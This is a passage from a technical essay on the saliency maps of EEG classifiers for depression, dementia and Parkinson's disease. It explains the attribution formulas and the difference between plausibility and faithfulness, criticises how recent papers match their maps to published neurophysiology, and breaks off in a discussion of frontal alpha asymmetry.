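# Comparing saliency maps of EEG classifiers with known neurophysiology: what agreement shows about a model

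## EEG classifiers, saliency maps and the two things a map can be checked against

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages at electrodes on the scalp. Neurologists have read these recordings by eye for close to a century, and neural networks now classify them too, for example by whether the person has depression or is healthy, or is resting or doing mental arithmetic. These networks output a label without an explanation, so their developers often add a saliency map, which scores each input value by its importance to the output. They plot the scores as colours on a diagram of the head seen from above, compare the bright patches with what neuroscientists have reported about the same condition, and count agreement in the model's favour.

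The practice is fairly new. For *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023) searched the literature in November 2021 and found close to 6,000 papers on deep learning and EEG, but only 33 that explained a model in any way. Those 33 most often used the gradient, the simplest kind of map.

### What the electrodes pick up

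A scalp electrode is large and far from any neuron, so it registers only the summed activity of very many neurons acting together. When neurons fire, their spikes reach about 100 millivolts but last 0.3 milliseconds, too short for many of them to coincide. The potentials that arise where a neuron receives input from another are far weaker, but they last 10 to 20 milliseconds, which is long enough to add up, as the *Review on solving the forward problem in EEG source analysis* explains. *Computational Models in Electroencephalography* describes how pyramidal cells, the main neurons of the cortex, are aligned side by side at right angles to its surface, so their electrical fields reinforce each other.

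Each electrode supplies one channel, and its name gives its position on the scalp. Acharya, Hani and colleagues describe the naming scheme in the American Clinical Neurophysiology Society's *Guideline 2*. Letters give the row from front to back: Fp just above the eyes, then F (frontal), C (central), P (parietal) and O (occipital), with T (temporal) at the sides. Odd numbers are on the left, even numbers are on the right, and z marks the midline. Numbers increase with distance from the midline. The letters don't always match the anatomy. The brain has no central lobe, as the Wisconsin Sleep Cohort's *Electrode Visual* (2021) points out. P7 and P8 sit over the rear of the temporal lobe, despite the P, and Acharya and colleagues want trainees to learn this as a special case. These names are easy to misread. For example, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DSAINet*, a general-purpose EEG classifier,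 list P7 among the sites that make their attention map "fronto-parietal".

Analysts also split the signal into frequency bands. *Resting-state EEG associated with clinical measures to predict upper limb motor recovery*, a stroke study, uses a typical set: delta from 0.5 to 4 hertz, theta to 8, alpha to 13, beta to 30 and gamma to 60. These limits are conventions and vary between laboratories. *Traumatic Brain Injury Detection Using Electrophysiological Methods* quotes a set in which alpha begins at 7.5 hertz, so it would class a 7.8 hertz rhythm as alpha rather than theta.

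EEG locates brain activity poorly. In volume conduction, current from one source in the brain spreads through tissue, fluid, skull and skin and reaches many electrodes with no measurable delay. The mixing extends over more than 5 centimetres of scalp, according to *Characteristics of Spontaneous Anterior–Posterior Oscillation-Frequency Convergences in the Alpha Band*, which used a spatial filter to reduce it to between 1 and 3 centimetres. *Simultaneous EEG-fMRI* notes that working back from scalp voltages to their sources is an ill-posed problem, since different arrangements of sources can produce the same voltages. So a bright patch at F3 refers to the signal at the F3 electrode, and the active neurons may lie elsewhere. And because neighbouring electrodes carry much the same signal, a network can draw on F3, Fz or a blend of the two with little change in accuracy. It can even use a channel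 as a suppressor variable, only to cancel noise in another channel.

### From recording to class score

The depression classifier of Ma and colleagues, for example, takes five seconds of EEG from 19 electrodes at 200 samples per second, an array of 19 rows and 1,000 columns. Short learned filters slide along each row and respond to particular waveforms. Another set of weights then combines the 19 rows at each time point into 32 new signals. Averaging over neighbouring time points shortens the time axis to about 31 steps, and the network turns each step into a list of 40 numbers called a token. Further filters and attention layers mix the tokens, a weighted average condenses them, and a last layer computes one number per class, called a logit. The network predicts the class with the highest logit. It has about 77,000 adjustable weights, very few by current standards.

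The step that combines the electrode rows matters most for scalp maps, because after it no part of the network corresponds to a single electrode. To relate the logit to one electrode, such as F3, a researcher has to trace it back through every layer to the input, which is what attribution methods are designed to do.

### Six formulas for importance

Here $x$ is the array, $x_i$ is one of its 19,000 values (one channel at one moment), and $f(x)$ is the logit of the class in question. An attribution method gives every $x_i$ a score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) compares the main families of methods and concludes that all of them make assumptions, so what a map means depends on the formula used to compute it.

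The absolute gradient is saliency in the narrow sense of the word:

$$s_i=\left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

It gives the rate at which the logit would change if the voltage $x_i$ changed very slightly. Input times gradient multiplies the slope by the voltage itself,

$$s_i=x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

and so estimates what the voltage contributed to the logit.

Gradient maps and input-times-gradient maps measure different things and can rank the same channels differently. Suppose a model takes a single time point from two channels, F3 at the front of the head and O1 at the back, and computes the logit for "depressed" as $f=3x_{F3}+x_{O1}$. In one recording, F3 is 2 microvolts and O1 is 10, so the logit is 16. The gradient is 3 for F3 and 1 for O1, which ranks F3 first. That ranking is the same for every recording because a linear model's gradient doesn't depend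 on the input. Input times gradient is 6 for F3 and 10 for O1, which ranks O1 first. A reader who expects depression to show at the front of the head will favor the gradient map and distrust the other, though both come from the same model and recording. Ma and colleagues rescale every channel to the same spread before training, which narrows the gap between the maps on average, but they can still differ at any given moment.

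Now put a ceiling of 4 on what O1 can add, so that $f=3x_{F3}+\min(x_{O1},4)$. At 10 microvolts O1 is well past the ceiling. Its slope is zero and both formulas score it zero, yet setting O1 to zero would cost the model 4 of its 10 points. Integrated Gradients repairs this by collecting slopes along a straight route from a reference input $x'$, often all zeros, to the actual recording:

$$s_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

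Each electrode's score is the distance its value travels from the reference to the recording, multiplied by the average slope of the logit along the way. For O1 the slope is 1 for the first 40 percent of the route and 0 afterwards, which gives 10 × 0.4 = 4. F3 gets 6. The scores sum to 10, exactly the difference between the logit for the recording and the logit for the reference, a property called completeness. The drawback is that the scores depend on the choice of reference. A flat line is convenient, but no living head produces one, and Sarpong and Commey warn that training does not constrain a network's slopes on inputs unlike its training data.

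DeepLIFT gets a similar result in a single backward pass. It replaces each slope by a ratio, the change in a unit's output since the reference divided by the change in its input, and combines these ratios layer by layer into a multiplier $m_i$:

$$s_i=m_i\,(x_i-x'_i),\qquad \sum_i s_i=f(x)-f(x')$$

In the model with the ceiling, the multiplier for O1 is 4/10 and its score is again 4.

| Method (reference: all zeros) | Plain sum: F3 | Plain sum: O1 | With ceiling: F3 | With ceiling: O1 |
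|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute gradient | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Input times gradient | 6 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 6 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 | 10 | 6 | 4 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the logit and passes it backwards. Each unit $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among the units $i$ that fed it, in proportion to what each one supplied through its connection weight $w_{ij}$:

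$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}x_{i'}w_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

Grad-CAM stops at an inner layer and works with that layer's feature maps $A^k$, the outputs of its filters:

$$L=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is the average slope of the logit with respect to map $k$, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The result highlights positions where filters that favour the class respond strongly. Its resolution can be no finer than that of the layer it comes from. In a network like that of Ma and colleagues, Grad-CAM on a late layer could show when something happened but not at which electrode. *PRiSE-EEG* (2026), which presents Grad-CAM scalp maps for dementia and mental workload, computes its weights with respect to the original EEG features.

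Some of these methods are equivalent under certain conditions, which Sarpong and Commey list. For instance, in a network with ReLU units and no bias terms, a common version of LRP is equivalent to input times gradient. Two maps that agree may therefore provide only one piece of evidence.

### From thousands of scores to one coloured head

One depression recording yields 19,000 scores, and the scalp map has room for 19. The usual bridge is an average. For channel $c$, over $N$ recordings of $T$ time points each,

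$$M_c=\frac{1}{NT}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left|\frac{\partial f(x^{(n)})}{\partial x^{(n)}_{c,t}}\right|$$

Ma and colleagues publish averaged maps but give no formula for the underlying saliency.

Averaging a saliency map over time removes information about both timing and frequency. A model that responds to a 10-hertz rhythm at O1 can have the same scalp map as one that responds to a 25-hertz rhythm there. A neurologist would call these different findings, since the first rhythm is alpha and the second is beta.

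Taking the absolute value is useful because brain rhythms swing between positive and negative, so signed contributions tend to cancel when averaged. For example, +10 at the crest of a wave and −10 in the trough average to zero. But removing the sign also gives the same colour to channels that push the logit towards "depressed" and channels that push it towards "healthy". *Separating Diagnosis from Disease Representation* (2026), which presents a model for depression and Parkinson's disease, uses the unsigned gradient to identify regions but keeps a signed version for the frequency band and direction of the effect. More papers could do this with very little extra work.

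The map also depends on which recordings are averaged. For the disease data sets, Ma and colleagues average over patients and leave out the healthy controls. They also average over cross-validation folds, each of which trains a separate network, so the published map combines several models. Data preparation can also affect where a map peaks. *EEG-PRIME* (2026), a classifier that combines EEG with text descriptions of the task, interpolates every recording to 65 standard positions before the network receives it, so a map of such a network can peak at a position where the recording had no electrode.

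### Plausibility and faithfulness

The vocabulary for judging such maps comes from research on language models. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separated two properties that papers had been mixing up. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg took both terms from earlier writers, who they said rarely named the property they were testing. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that is convincing but wrong about the model. This may be the worst case, because the judge will rely on the explanation. A neurologist who sees a tidy frontal map of a depression classifier is in much the same position, since the map could be convincing even if it is wrong about the model.

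One of their rules, that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, applies directly to EEG. People who don't know how a model works can only report whether an explanation appeals to them, and people who already know wouldn't need one. Two months later, in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they described plausibility as persuasiveness, regardless of whether the model is right or the explanation is faithful. For an EEG map, plausibility is agreement with what experts already believe about the brain. Published findings record those beliefs, so comparing a map with the literature tests plausibility, however careful the comparison is. *LI-DSN* (2026) is unusually straightforward about this and presents its saliency maps as a check of "neurophysiological plausibility". *PRiSE-EEG* labels its maps "the region of model interest", which is a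 claim about the model and needs a different kind of support.

Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat map as a claim that some inputs matter more than others. If the claim is right, deleting the inputs with high scores should change the output more than deleting others. This test assumes that inputs contribute independently of one another, which Jacovi and Goldberg report without endorsing. EEG data violate this assumption badly because volume conduction leaves much of F3's signal at Fz after F3 is deleted. *Separating Diagnosis from Disease Representation* ran this type of test on brain regions, comparing their ranking by gradient with their ranking by deletion. The rank correlation was 0.59 for Parkinson's disease and 0.31 for depression. The paper counts both as agreement, but I would call 0.31 weak at best.

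No test fully settles whether an explanation is faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes validating faithfulness as an open problem because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly. They rely on proxies instead, and the results can vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg expected this difficulty and called for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no.

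Plausibility and faithfulness can even conflict. Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2022), in *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models*, trained networks on three sets of functional MRI scans, which track blood oxygen in the brain. They measured plausibility by comparing each map with a standard statistical analysis of the same scans, and faithfulness by checking whether the model needed the marked locations. Gradient-type maps were closer to the standard analysis, while DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and LRP described the model better. Thomas and colleagues therefore recommend the gradient family to researchers who want to learn about the brain and the others to those who want to learn about the model. The advice for brain researchers is debatable, because if the best map is the one closest to the standard analysis, they could use that analysis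 instead. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that a plausible map is faithful.

All four combinations of the two properties can occur in EEG.

When a person imagines moving a hand, rhythms over the motor cortex weaken, most clearly around electrodes C3 and C4. If the map for a classifier of imagined movement peaks there, and the classifier's accuracy collapses without those channels, the map is both plausible and faithful. The peaks alone prove little. Ma and colleagues found sharp peaks at C3 and C4 in one data set, but they had kept only 20 electrodes, all over the motor cortex, so the map could hardly have peaked anywhere an expert would find implausible.

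A saliency map can be plausible without being faithful to the model. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal tested saliency methods on simulated EEG with a known scalp pattern. GradCAM++ and ScoreCAM, two variants of Grad-CAM, were among the methods that matched the pattern best. But their maps changed very little after the researchers scrambled the network's weights or shuffled the training labels, so the maps cannot be descriptions of what the network learned.

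Maps that are faithful to the model but neurophysiologically implausible are the most likely to be thrown away. Suppose a network has learned to detect tension in the jaw muscles, and an accurate map highlights electrodes T7 and T8 for a task that should involve the back of the head. The map looks wrong, even though it correctly shows what the network uses. Networks can learn from artifacts (signals from muscles, eyes or equipment). Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal cite earlier work in which one did, and reviews in which 60 to 70 percent of deep-learning EEG studies took no steps against artifacts.

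In the same simulations, Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values during the backward pass, was among the worst methods at recovering the scalp pattern, and its maps changed little under scrambling.

### Three claims that get run together

Ma and colleagues conclude from their maps that the network learns "physiologically meaningful" representations. That phrase combines three claims, and the truth of one does not guarantee the truth of the next.

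A saliency map is faithful if it accurately describes the model. Evidence of faithfulness has to come from experiments on the network, such as deleting inputs or scrambling weights.

A saliency map that peaks at Fp1 and Fp2 can't show whether the model uses brain activity, even if the map is perfectly faithful to the model. Those electrodes sit just above the eyes and pick up blinks and eye movements along with signals from the frontal cortex. Finding out which the model uses requires recordings of the eyes and muscles, or retesting the model on cleaned signals.

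Evidence that the brain activity is a marker of the condition has to come from people. The Parkinson's dataset that Ma and colleagues used has 15 patients and 16 healthy controls, and they kept only the patients' sessions recorded on medication. A network could therefore pick up real cortical activity, and a map could show it accurately, even if the activity reflected the drug rather than the disease. Recordings of patients off medication would help separate the two. *Separating Diagnosis from Disease Representation* is more careful about claiming a marker. It calls its high-scoring regions "hypothesis-generating" and leaves their validation as brain stimulation targets to future work.

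## How papers compare a saliency map with published brain findings

Ma and colleagues published DSAINet in April 2026. It is a good example because they kept the network's design fixed and interpreted the same kind of saliency map for depression, dementia, Parkinson's disease, mental workload and attention.

### From a trained network to a citation

Ma and colleagues first split people, rather than recordings, into groups, so that nobody's EEG appeared in both training and testing. They made ten groups for four of these data sets and five for the Parkinson's disease data set, which had only 31 people. Each group served once as the test set for a new network trained on most of the others. They repeated this with five random seeds, which set the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights. That gave 50 trained networks per data set, or 25 for Parkinson's disease.

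They then computed saliency, averaged it across all the test groups (for the disorders, over patients only) and plotted it as colours on a drawing of the head. They picked out the electrodes with the strongest colours. For each condition, they cited one earlier study and wrote that the map was consistent with it.

For depression, they cited *Multivariate Pattern Analysis of EEG-Based Functional Connectivity* (Peng, Xia and colleagues, 2019), and for dementia, *Deep-learning-based imaging-classification identified cingulate island sign in dementia with Lewy bodies* (Iizuka, Fukasawa and Kameyama, 2019). For Parkinson's, they cited a 2013 paper by Han and colleagues on EEG abnormalities in the early stage of the disease. For workload, they cited a 2021 paper by Kakkos and colleagues on distinguishing levels of workload regardless of the task. For attention, they cited a 2016 paper by Liu and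 colleagues, who combined EEG with functional MRI to study how people prepare to attend to something they are about to see.

| Data set and classes | People | Channels | Accuracy | Peak electrodes | Cited finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mumtaz2017: depression, healthy | 63 | 19 | 89.3% | F3, F4, Fz | Peng and colleagues: altered connectivity in depression |
| ADFTD: Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia, healthy | 88 | 19 | 59.7% | Fp1, O2, P4, P8; also T7 for frontotemporal dementia | Iizuka and colleagues: blood flow in dementia with Lewy bodies |
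| Rockhill2021: Parkinson's disease, healthy | 31 | 32 | 75.9% | AF3/F3, F4/F8, CP2/P4 | Han and colleagues: EEG in early Parkinson's disease |
| EEGMat: mental arithmetic, rest | 36 | 19 | 72.8% | Fp1, Fp2, towards F3/Fz; weaker at P3, P4 | Kakkos and colleagues: EEG signs of workload |
| Shin2018: attention task, rest | 26 | 28 | 84.8% | AFF5, AFF6, AFz, F1/F2, P7, P4, POz, O2 | Liu and colleagues: control of visual attention |

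Electrode names such as AF, CP and PO refer to intermediate rows. AF lies between Fp and F, CP between C and P, and PO between P and O.

The accuracy column matters for reading the maps because a saliency map reflects a network's mistakes as well as its correct classifications. The depression network is right about nine times in ten on people who were not in its training data. The dementia network chooses among three classes and misclassifies two in five segments. For comparison, a program that always answered "Alzheimer's" would be right for 36 of the 88 people, or 41 percent. Ma and colleagues do not mention removing misclassified recordings before averaging. If they kept them, the Alzheimer's map includes many recordings that the network classified as frontotemporal dementia or healthy.

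### What the cited studies measured

Peng and colleagues recorded 27 patients with depression and 28 matched controls, who sat for five minutes with their eyes closed under a net of 128 electrodes. They weren't measuring activity at single electrodes. For every pair of channels they computed the phase lag index,

$$\mathrm{PLI}_{xy}=\Big|\big\langle \operatorname{sign}[\theta_x(t)-\theta_y(t)]\big\rangle\Big|,$$

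where $\theta_x(t)$ is the position of signal $x$ within its cycle at time $t$ and the angle brackets are an average over time. The index is 1 if one signal always leads the other and 0 if neither leads consistently. A single source that reaches both electrodes at the same instant gives neither of them a lead, so the index discounts volume conduction. With 128 channels there are 8,128 pairs. Peng and colleagues ranked the pairs by how well they separated patients from controls and passed the best ones to a simple classifier, which got more than 92 percent of people right.

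Peng and colleagues' analysis assigns values to pairs of electrodes, whereas a bright patch at F3 on a saliency map belongs to a single electrode. Comparing the two requires a rule for relating pairs to single electrodes, and Ma and colleagues give none. They cite the study for "similar frontal abnormalities", but Peng and colleagues' summary is broader, saying that depression affects activity in "nearly the whole cortex". A frontal map fits that summary, but so would an occipital map with its peak at O1.

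The dementia citation is harder to defend. Iizuka and colleagues used SPECT rather than EEG. SPECT images blood flow in the brain by detecting an injected radioactive tracer with a gamma camera. Their training set had 80 people with dementia with Lewy bodies, 80 with Alzheimer's disease, 80 with normal cognition and none with frontotemporal dementia. Their main result concerns dementia with Lewy bodies, but the ADFTD recordings that Ma and colleagues used have no Lewy body group. The two studies share only Alzheimer's disease and healthy controls.

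The cited result is the cingulate island sign. In dementia with Lewy bodies, blood flow in the posterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the brain towards the back, is better preserved than in surrounding areas. Iizuka and colleagues trained a network on blood flow images and applied Grad-CAM to it. The heat map marked the sign in 61 of the 80 Lewy body images, clearly in 48. The evidence behind the citation is therefore partly a saliency map of another classifier. It also gives little support for the asymmetry in Ma and colleagues' dementia maps, which peak at the left front and the right back. Iizuka and colleagues added a mirror image of every scan to the training data, which pushes a network to treat the two sides alike.

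A highlighted region can also mean different things in the two studies being compared. Iizuka and colleagues noticed that their heat maps highlighted only regions where blood flow was preserved, in both Alzheimer's disease and dementia with Lewy bodies. For Alzheimer's disease, these regions included the occipital lobe. The network therefore relied on regions that were still working. Ma and colleagues cite this study to support the reading that a bright patch at O2 reflects "disease-related cortical dysfunction", which is the opposite of what the cited heat maps show. Iizuka and colleagues also review earlier work in which Alzheimer's disease reduces blood flow in the parietal cortex and the posterior cingulate. That work gives some support to a posterior map, so it would have made sense to cite it instead.

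The other three citations match their subjects more closely, though not exactly. Liu and colleagues studied attention in anticipation of a stimulus, whereas the Shin2018 network separates people doing a task from people at rest, and these states differ in many ways besides attention. Han and colleagues studied early Parkinson's disease, while the Rockhill2021 patients had taken their medication before the recording.

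Both Peng and colleagues and Iizuka and colleagues built classifiers, so part of the agreement is between one classifier and another. *EEG-PRIME*, from August 2026, relies more heavily on such comparisons. It interprets saliency maps for imagined movement, emotion and silent speech, and supports each interpretation with one citation. All three cited papers share authors with *EEG-PRIME* and present neural networks for decoding EEG. For emotion, the bright areas are on the left temporal and parieto-occipital scalp, which the paper describes as consistent with earlier work on the same benchmark, SEED. Two networks trained on the same recordings can easily agree because of something in those recordings, such as electrode placement or how people moved during the film clips. Agreement with an independent group's recordings would be stronger evidence.

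### What the comparison leaves out

Ma and colleagues give no formula for saliency, so readers can't tell whether they differentiated a logit, a probability or the training loss, which class they used, or whether the recordings came from the training or test set. *EEG-PRIME* is clearer. Its maps show the mean absolute gradient of the predicted class's score at each electrode, over correctly classified test samples. Leaving out the errors is reasonable if the aim is to study correct classifications, but it can exclude much of the data. For silent speech, the network's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on each class) is 48 percent, so the map leaves out roughly half of the test data, including every case in which the network used the wrong cue and failed.

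The maps in both papers show neither frequency nor direction. Frequency matters for the depression citation because Peng and colleagues found larger changes in the delta, theta and beta bands than in alpha. A network that relied entirely on alpha at F3 would contradict that finding but still produce a frontal map.

Ma and colleagues also did not write down beforehand where the peaks should be. According to textbooks, maps of imagined movement should peak over the motor cortex, around C3 and C4. On PhysioNet-MI, a data set with 64 channels, the map did peak around C3, C4 and their neighbours CP3 and CP4, but it also had peaks at FCz, FC2, F7 and F8. Ma and colleagues cite a second source, a 1996 review, to explain these extra peaks as compatible with frontal planning of movement. That explanation may well be right, but F7 and F8 are at the sides of the forehead, some way from the usual sites.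 If extra peaks can be explained with another citation instead of counting against the map, it is hard to think of a map that would fail the comparison.

A numerical score of agreement would help and isn't difficult to compute. Iizuka and colleagues measured the cingulate island sign as a ratio of blood flow between regions and correlated it with their network's output. Among the Lewy body patients, the correlation was 0.51 when the network was separating them from Alzheimer's patients, but only 0.20, and not statistically significant, when it was separating them from healthy people. So the sign mattered for the first decision but perhaps hardly at all for the second. A statement that the map was consistent with earlier findings would not have shown this difference. *EEG-PRIME* reports a correlation as well, of 0.83, between the network's internal attention weights and the weakening of motor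 rhythms, which measures agreement in timing rather than location. For a scalp map, an analyst could rank the 19 electrodes by saliency, rank them again by how much patients and controls differ in a chosen band, and correlate the two rankings.

Finally, Ma and colleagues give no control map. They trained 11 other networks on the same five data sets but printed no saliency maps for them. On depression, those networks scored between 82.7 and 87.8 percent, not far behind DSAINet. If the maps of all 12 networks peaked at F3, F4 and Fz, the pattern would probably come from the recordings rather than from anything particular to DSAINet. If the others peaked elsewhere and did nearly as well, the frontal sites would not be necessary for good performance. A map from a network trained on shuffled diagnoses would be even more informative, because shuffled diagnoses carry no information about depression.

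### A patients-only map is not a map of the disease

Averaging over patients alone suggests that the result belongs to the patients. In a model with two classes it doesn't, at least not by virtue of the averaging. The network computes a logit for "depressed", $z_D$, and one for "healthy", $z_H$, and a standard formula called softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_D=\frac{e^{z_D}}{e^{z_D}+e^{z_H}},\qquad p_H=1-p_D.$$

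Differentiating the second equation with respect to any input value $x_i$ gives

$$\frac{\partial p_H}{\partial x_i}=-\frac{\partial p_D}{\partial x_i},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \left|\frac{\partial p_H}{\partial x_i}\right|=\left|\frac{\partial p_D}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

A tiny change in the voltage at F3 that raises the probability of "depressed" lowers the probability of "healthy" by the same amount. Once the sign is removed, the maps for the two classes are therefore identical for any given recording. They show where the network is sensitive to the difference between the classes.

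Averaging over patients can therefore matter only because patients' recordings differ from controls' recordings. Even that difference doesn't change the map's pattern if the gap between the logits is linear, as in $z_D-z_H=3x_{F3}+x_{O1}$. The gradient of $p_D$ is then $3\,p_D\,p_H$ at F3 and $p_D\,p_H$ at O1. F3 is three times as bright as O1 in every recording, so a map of the 30 healthy controls would have the same pattern as a map of the patients. Real networks are nonlinear, so their two maps can differ. But Ma and colleagues show only the patients' map, so readers can't tell which features, if any, are particular to depression. They had the controls' recordings and could have printed both maps.

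The missing formula matters because, with probabilities, the factor $p_D\,p_H$ is 0.25 when the network is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99 percent sure. Other things being equal, a recording on which the network is undecided then counts about 25 times as much in the average as one on which it is nearly certain, and the map mostly describes recordings that are hard to classify.

Using logits removes the factor but introduces a different problem. Only the gap between the logits affects the decision, so a network can add the same quantity to both without changing any prediction. Let $z_D=5x_{T7}+1.5x_{F3}$ and $z_H=5x_{T7}-1.5x_{F3}$. The gap is $3x_{F3}$, so T7 has no influence on the diagnosis. But the gradient of either logit is 5 at T7 and only 1.5 in size at F3, so a logit map would be brightest at T7. Two logits can also have different gradients, so the equality above holds for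 probabilities but not in general for logits. Differentiating the gap avoids both problems.

ADFTD is an exception because it has three classes. The gradients of three probabilities that add up to 1 must add up to zero, but no two of them need to be equal in size. The Alzheimer's and frontotemporal maps could therefore differ because the network uses different features to identify the two diseases. But both maps emphasise Fp1, O2, P4 and P8, and the main difference is that T7 is stronger in the frontotemporal map.

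### How easily a map can match

How impressive a match is depends on how often a map with no relation to the condition would match as well. For the depression data this takes only some counting. The standard set of 19 electrodes has seven at the front: Fp1, Fp2, F7, F3, Fz, F4 and F8. Suppose a meaningless map has three peaks at random electrodes. The chance that at least one is frontal is

$$1-\binom{12}{3}\Big/\binom{19}{3}=1-\frac{220}{969}\approx 77\%,$$

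and the chance that all three are frontal is

$$\binom{7}{3}\Big/\binom{19}{3}=\frac{35}{969}\approx 3.6\%.$$

All three of the depression peaks were frontal, so at first sight the match looks like a rare event.

The second figure assumes that the peaks fall independently, but F3, Fz and F4 are adjacent. Volume conduction gives neighbouring electrodes similar signals, and plotting software smooths the colours between them. If the three peaks are really one randomly placed patch, the chance that it is centred on a frontal electrode is 7 in 19, or about 37 percent. The true chance is probably between 3.6 and 37 percent, and nearer the upper end if the map is smooth. This range still assumes that a peak is equally likely at every electrode, but blinks can shift peaks towards the front whatever the condition.

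A chance match becomes even more likely as the target gets wider. For workload, Ma and colleagues accept frontal and parietal sites. Adding P3, Pz and P4 brings the target to 10 of 19 electrodes, so one random patch falls within it 53 percent of the time. For dementia, they accept "anterior and posterior cortex". If that includes the frontal, parietal and occipital electrodes along with P7 and P8, the target covers 14 of the 19, and the chance rises to 74 percent. On the attention data, they name nine peaks among 28 channels. With about a third of the channels named, some overlap with a network described as fronto-parietal is almost certain.

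Imagined movement is a much stricter test. If only C3, C4, CP3 and CP4 count as hits on a 64-channel cap, a randomly placed patch would hit one of them 6 percent of the time. The PhysioNet-MI map is therefore better evidence than any of the five maps in the table, despite its stray frontal peaks.

Ma and colleagues matched all five conditions, which is some evidence against luck, but how much depends heavily on the chance of each match. If each had an even chance and they were independent, all five would occur together only 3 percent of the time. But researchers choose the citation after seeing the map, and for conditions with a large and varied literature they can usually find a paper that reports something in the right area. If that raises the chance to 90 percent per condition, all five would match 59 percent of the time.

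### How far a match should move a reader

Bayes' rule turns these chances into a change of belief. The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a reader thinks it 50 percent likely that a network relies on brain activity related to the condition. If it does, its map will match the literature with probability 0.9. If it relies on something else, the map will match with probability 0.6, a little above the 53 percent for a frontal or parietal patch, to allow for the choice of citation afterwards. After seeing a match, the reader should believe

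$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.6}=\frac{0.45}{0.75}=60\%.$$

The match raises the reader's confidence from 50 to 60 percent. This increase is too small to support a conclusion like Ma and colleagues' that the network learns "physiologically meaningful" representations.

A mismatch would have changed the same reader's belief much more. Its probability is 0.1 if the network uses the right activity and 0.4 if it doesn't, so belief falls from 50 to 20 percent. This is the best argument for comparing maps with published findings. A gradient map needs one backward pass per recording and no new data, and it can expose gross errors, so it would be careless not to check. If someone loaded the electrodes in the wrong order, a map of imagined movement would probably peak far from C3 and C4. If one electrode had a loose contact in most of the patients and few of the controls, the map might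 shrink to a single bright dot. Ma and colleagues also point out that their maps differ between data sets, and they take this as a sign that the network adapts to each task instead of relying on a fixed spatial bias. This is some evidence for their view, because they used the same design for every data set, and a pattern built into the design should have appeared in all the maps. But the maps could also differ because the caps, the people and the artifacts differ.

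Comparing maps with published findings can catch errors only if a map can fail the comparison and the failure is published. Ma and colleagues show nine maps and describe none as a mismatch. *EEG-PRIME* fine-tuned its network on 16 data sets and shows maps for four that it calls representative, all of which match published findings. The 16 include the mental arithmetic recordings that Ma and colleagues used, but *EEG-PRIME* shows no workload map to compare with theirs.

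A match would be stronger evidence if the prediction were fixed in advance. Suppose researchers named the electrodes, the frequency band and the direction of the effect before training, and a network that relied on something else had only a 0.1 chance of matching all three by luck. With the other numbers as before, a match would raise the reader's confidence that the network relied on the predicted effect from 50 to 90 percent.

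## Maps for depression, dementia and Parkinson's disease

Researchers can predict an electrode, a frequency band and a direction only if earlier studies agree on them. For depression, the obvious candidate is a difference between the left and right sides of the head, which researchers first reported in 1983 and still dispute.

### Frontal alpha asymmetry

Frontal alpha asymmetry compares the strength of the alpha rhythm at two matching electrodes, usually F3 on the left and F4 on the right. A 2022 meta-analysis, *The relationship between emotional regulation and hemispheric lateralization in depression*, gives the usual formula:

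$$\mathrm{FAA}=\ln P_{F4}-\ln P_{F3}$$

Here $P$ is alpha power, the average squared amplitude of the rhythm. The index is negative when alpha is stronger on the left. Strong alpha usually means that the cortex is less active, so a negative index suggests an underactive left frontal cortex. According to the theory, activity on the left helps people approach rewarding things, and activity on the right helps them withdraw from unpleasant ones. Depressed people, who tend to withdraw, should therefore have a more negative index than healthy people.

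In *No relationship between frontal alpha asymmetry and depressive disorders*, Kołodziej, Magnuski and colleagues (2021) tested for this relationship in five data sets with 388 people in total. They ran a multiverse analysis, which repeats the comparison under many defensible choices, in this case of electrodes, spatial filtering, statistical test and whether to adjust for age, sex and education. Only 13 of their 270 analyses were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about 13.5 at the usual 5 percent threshold.

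Some of the significant results also contradicted each other. In one data set, the index at F3 and F4 was 0.57 standard deviations more negative in patients than in controls, as the theory predicts. In another, it was 0.74 standard deviations more positive in patients. Adjusting for age, sex and education increased the first difference to 0.79 and reduced the second to 0.54, which was no longer significant. Without the adjustment but with a spatial filter that reduces volume conduction, the differences were 0.04 and 0.21, and neither was significant.

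Reviews disagree too. *Frontal alpha asymmetry as a diagnostic marker in depression* (2017), a meta-analysis of studies that used F3 and F4, concluded that the index does not reliably separate patients from controls. A later paper by the same group, *Stability of frontal alpha asymmetry in depressed patients during antidepressant treatment*, described one exception. Among severely depressed people over 53, women had more alpha on the right than their healthy peers, while men had more on the left. If that is correct, the mix of age and sex in a sample could shift its average asymmetry in either direction.

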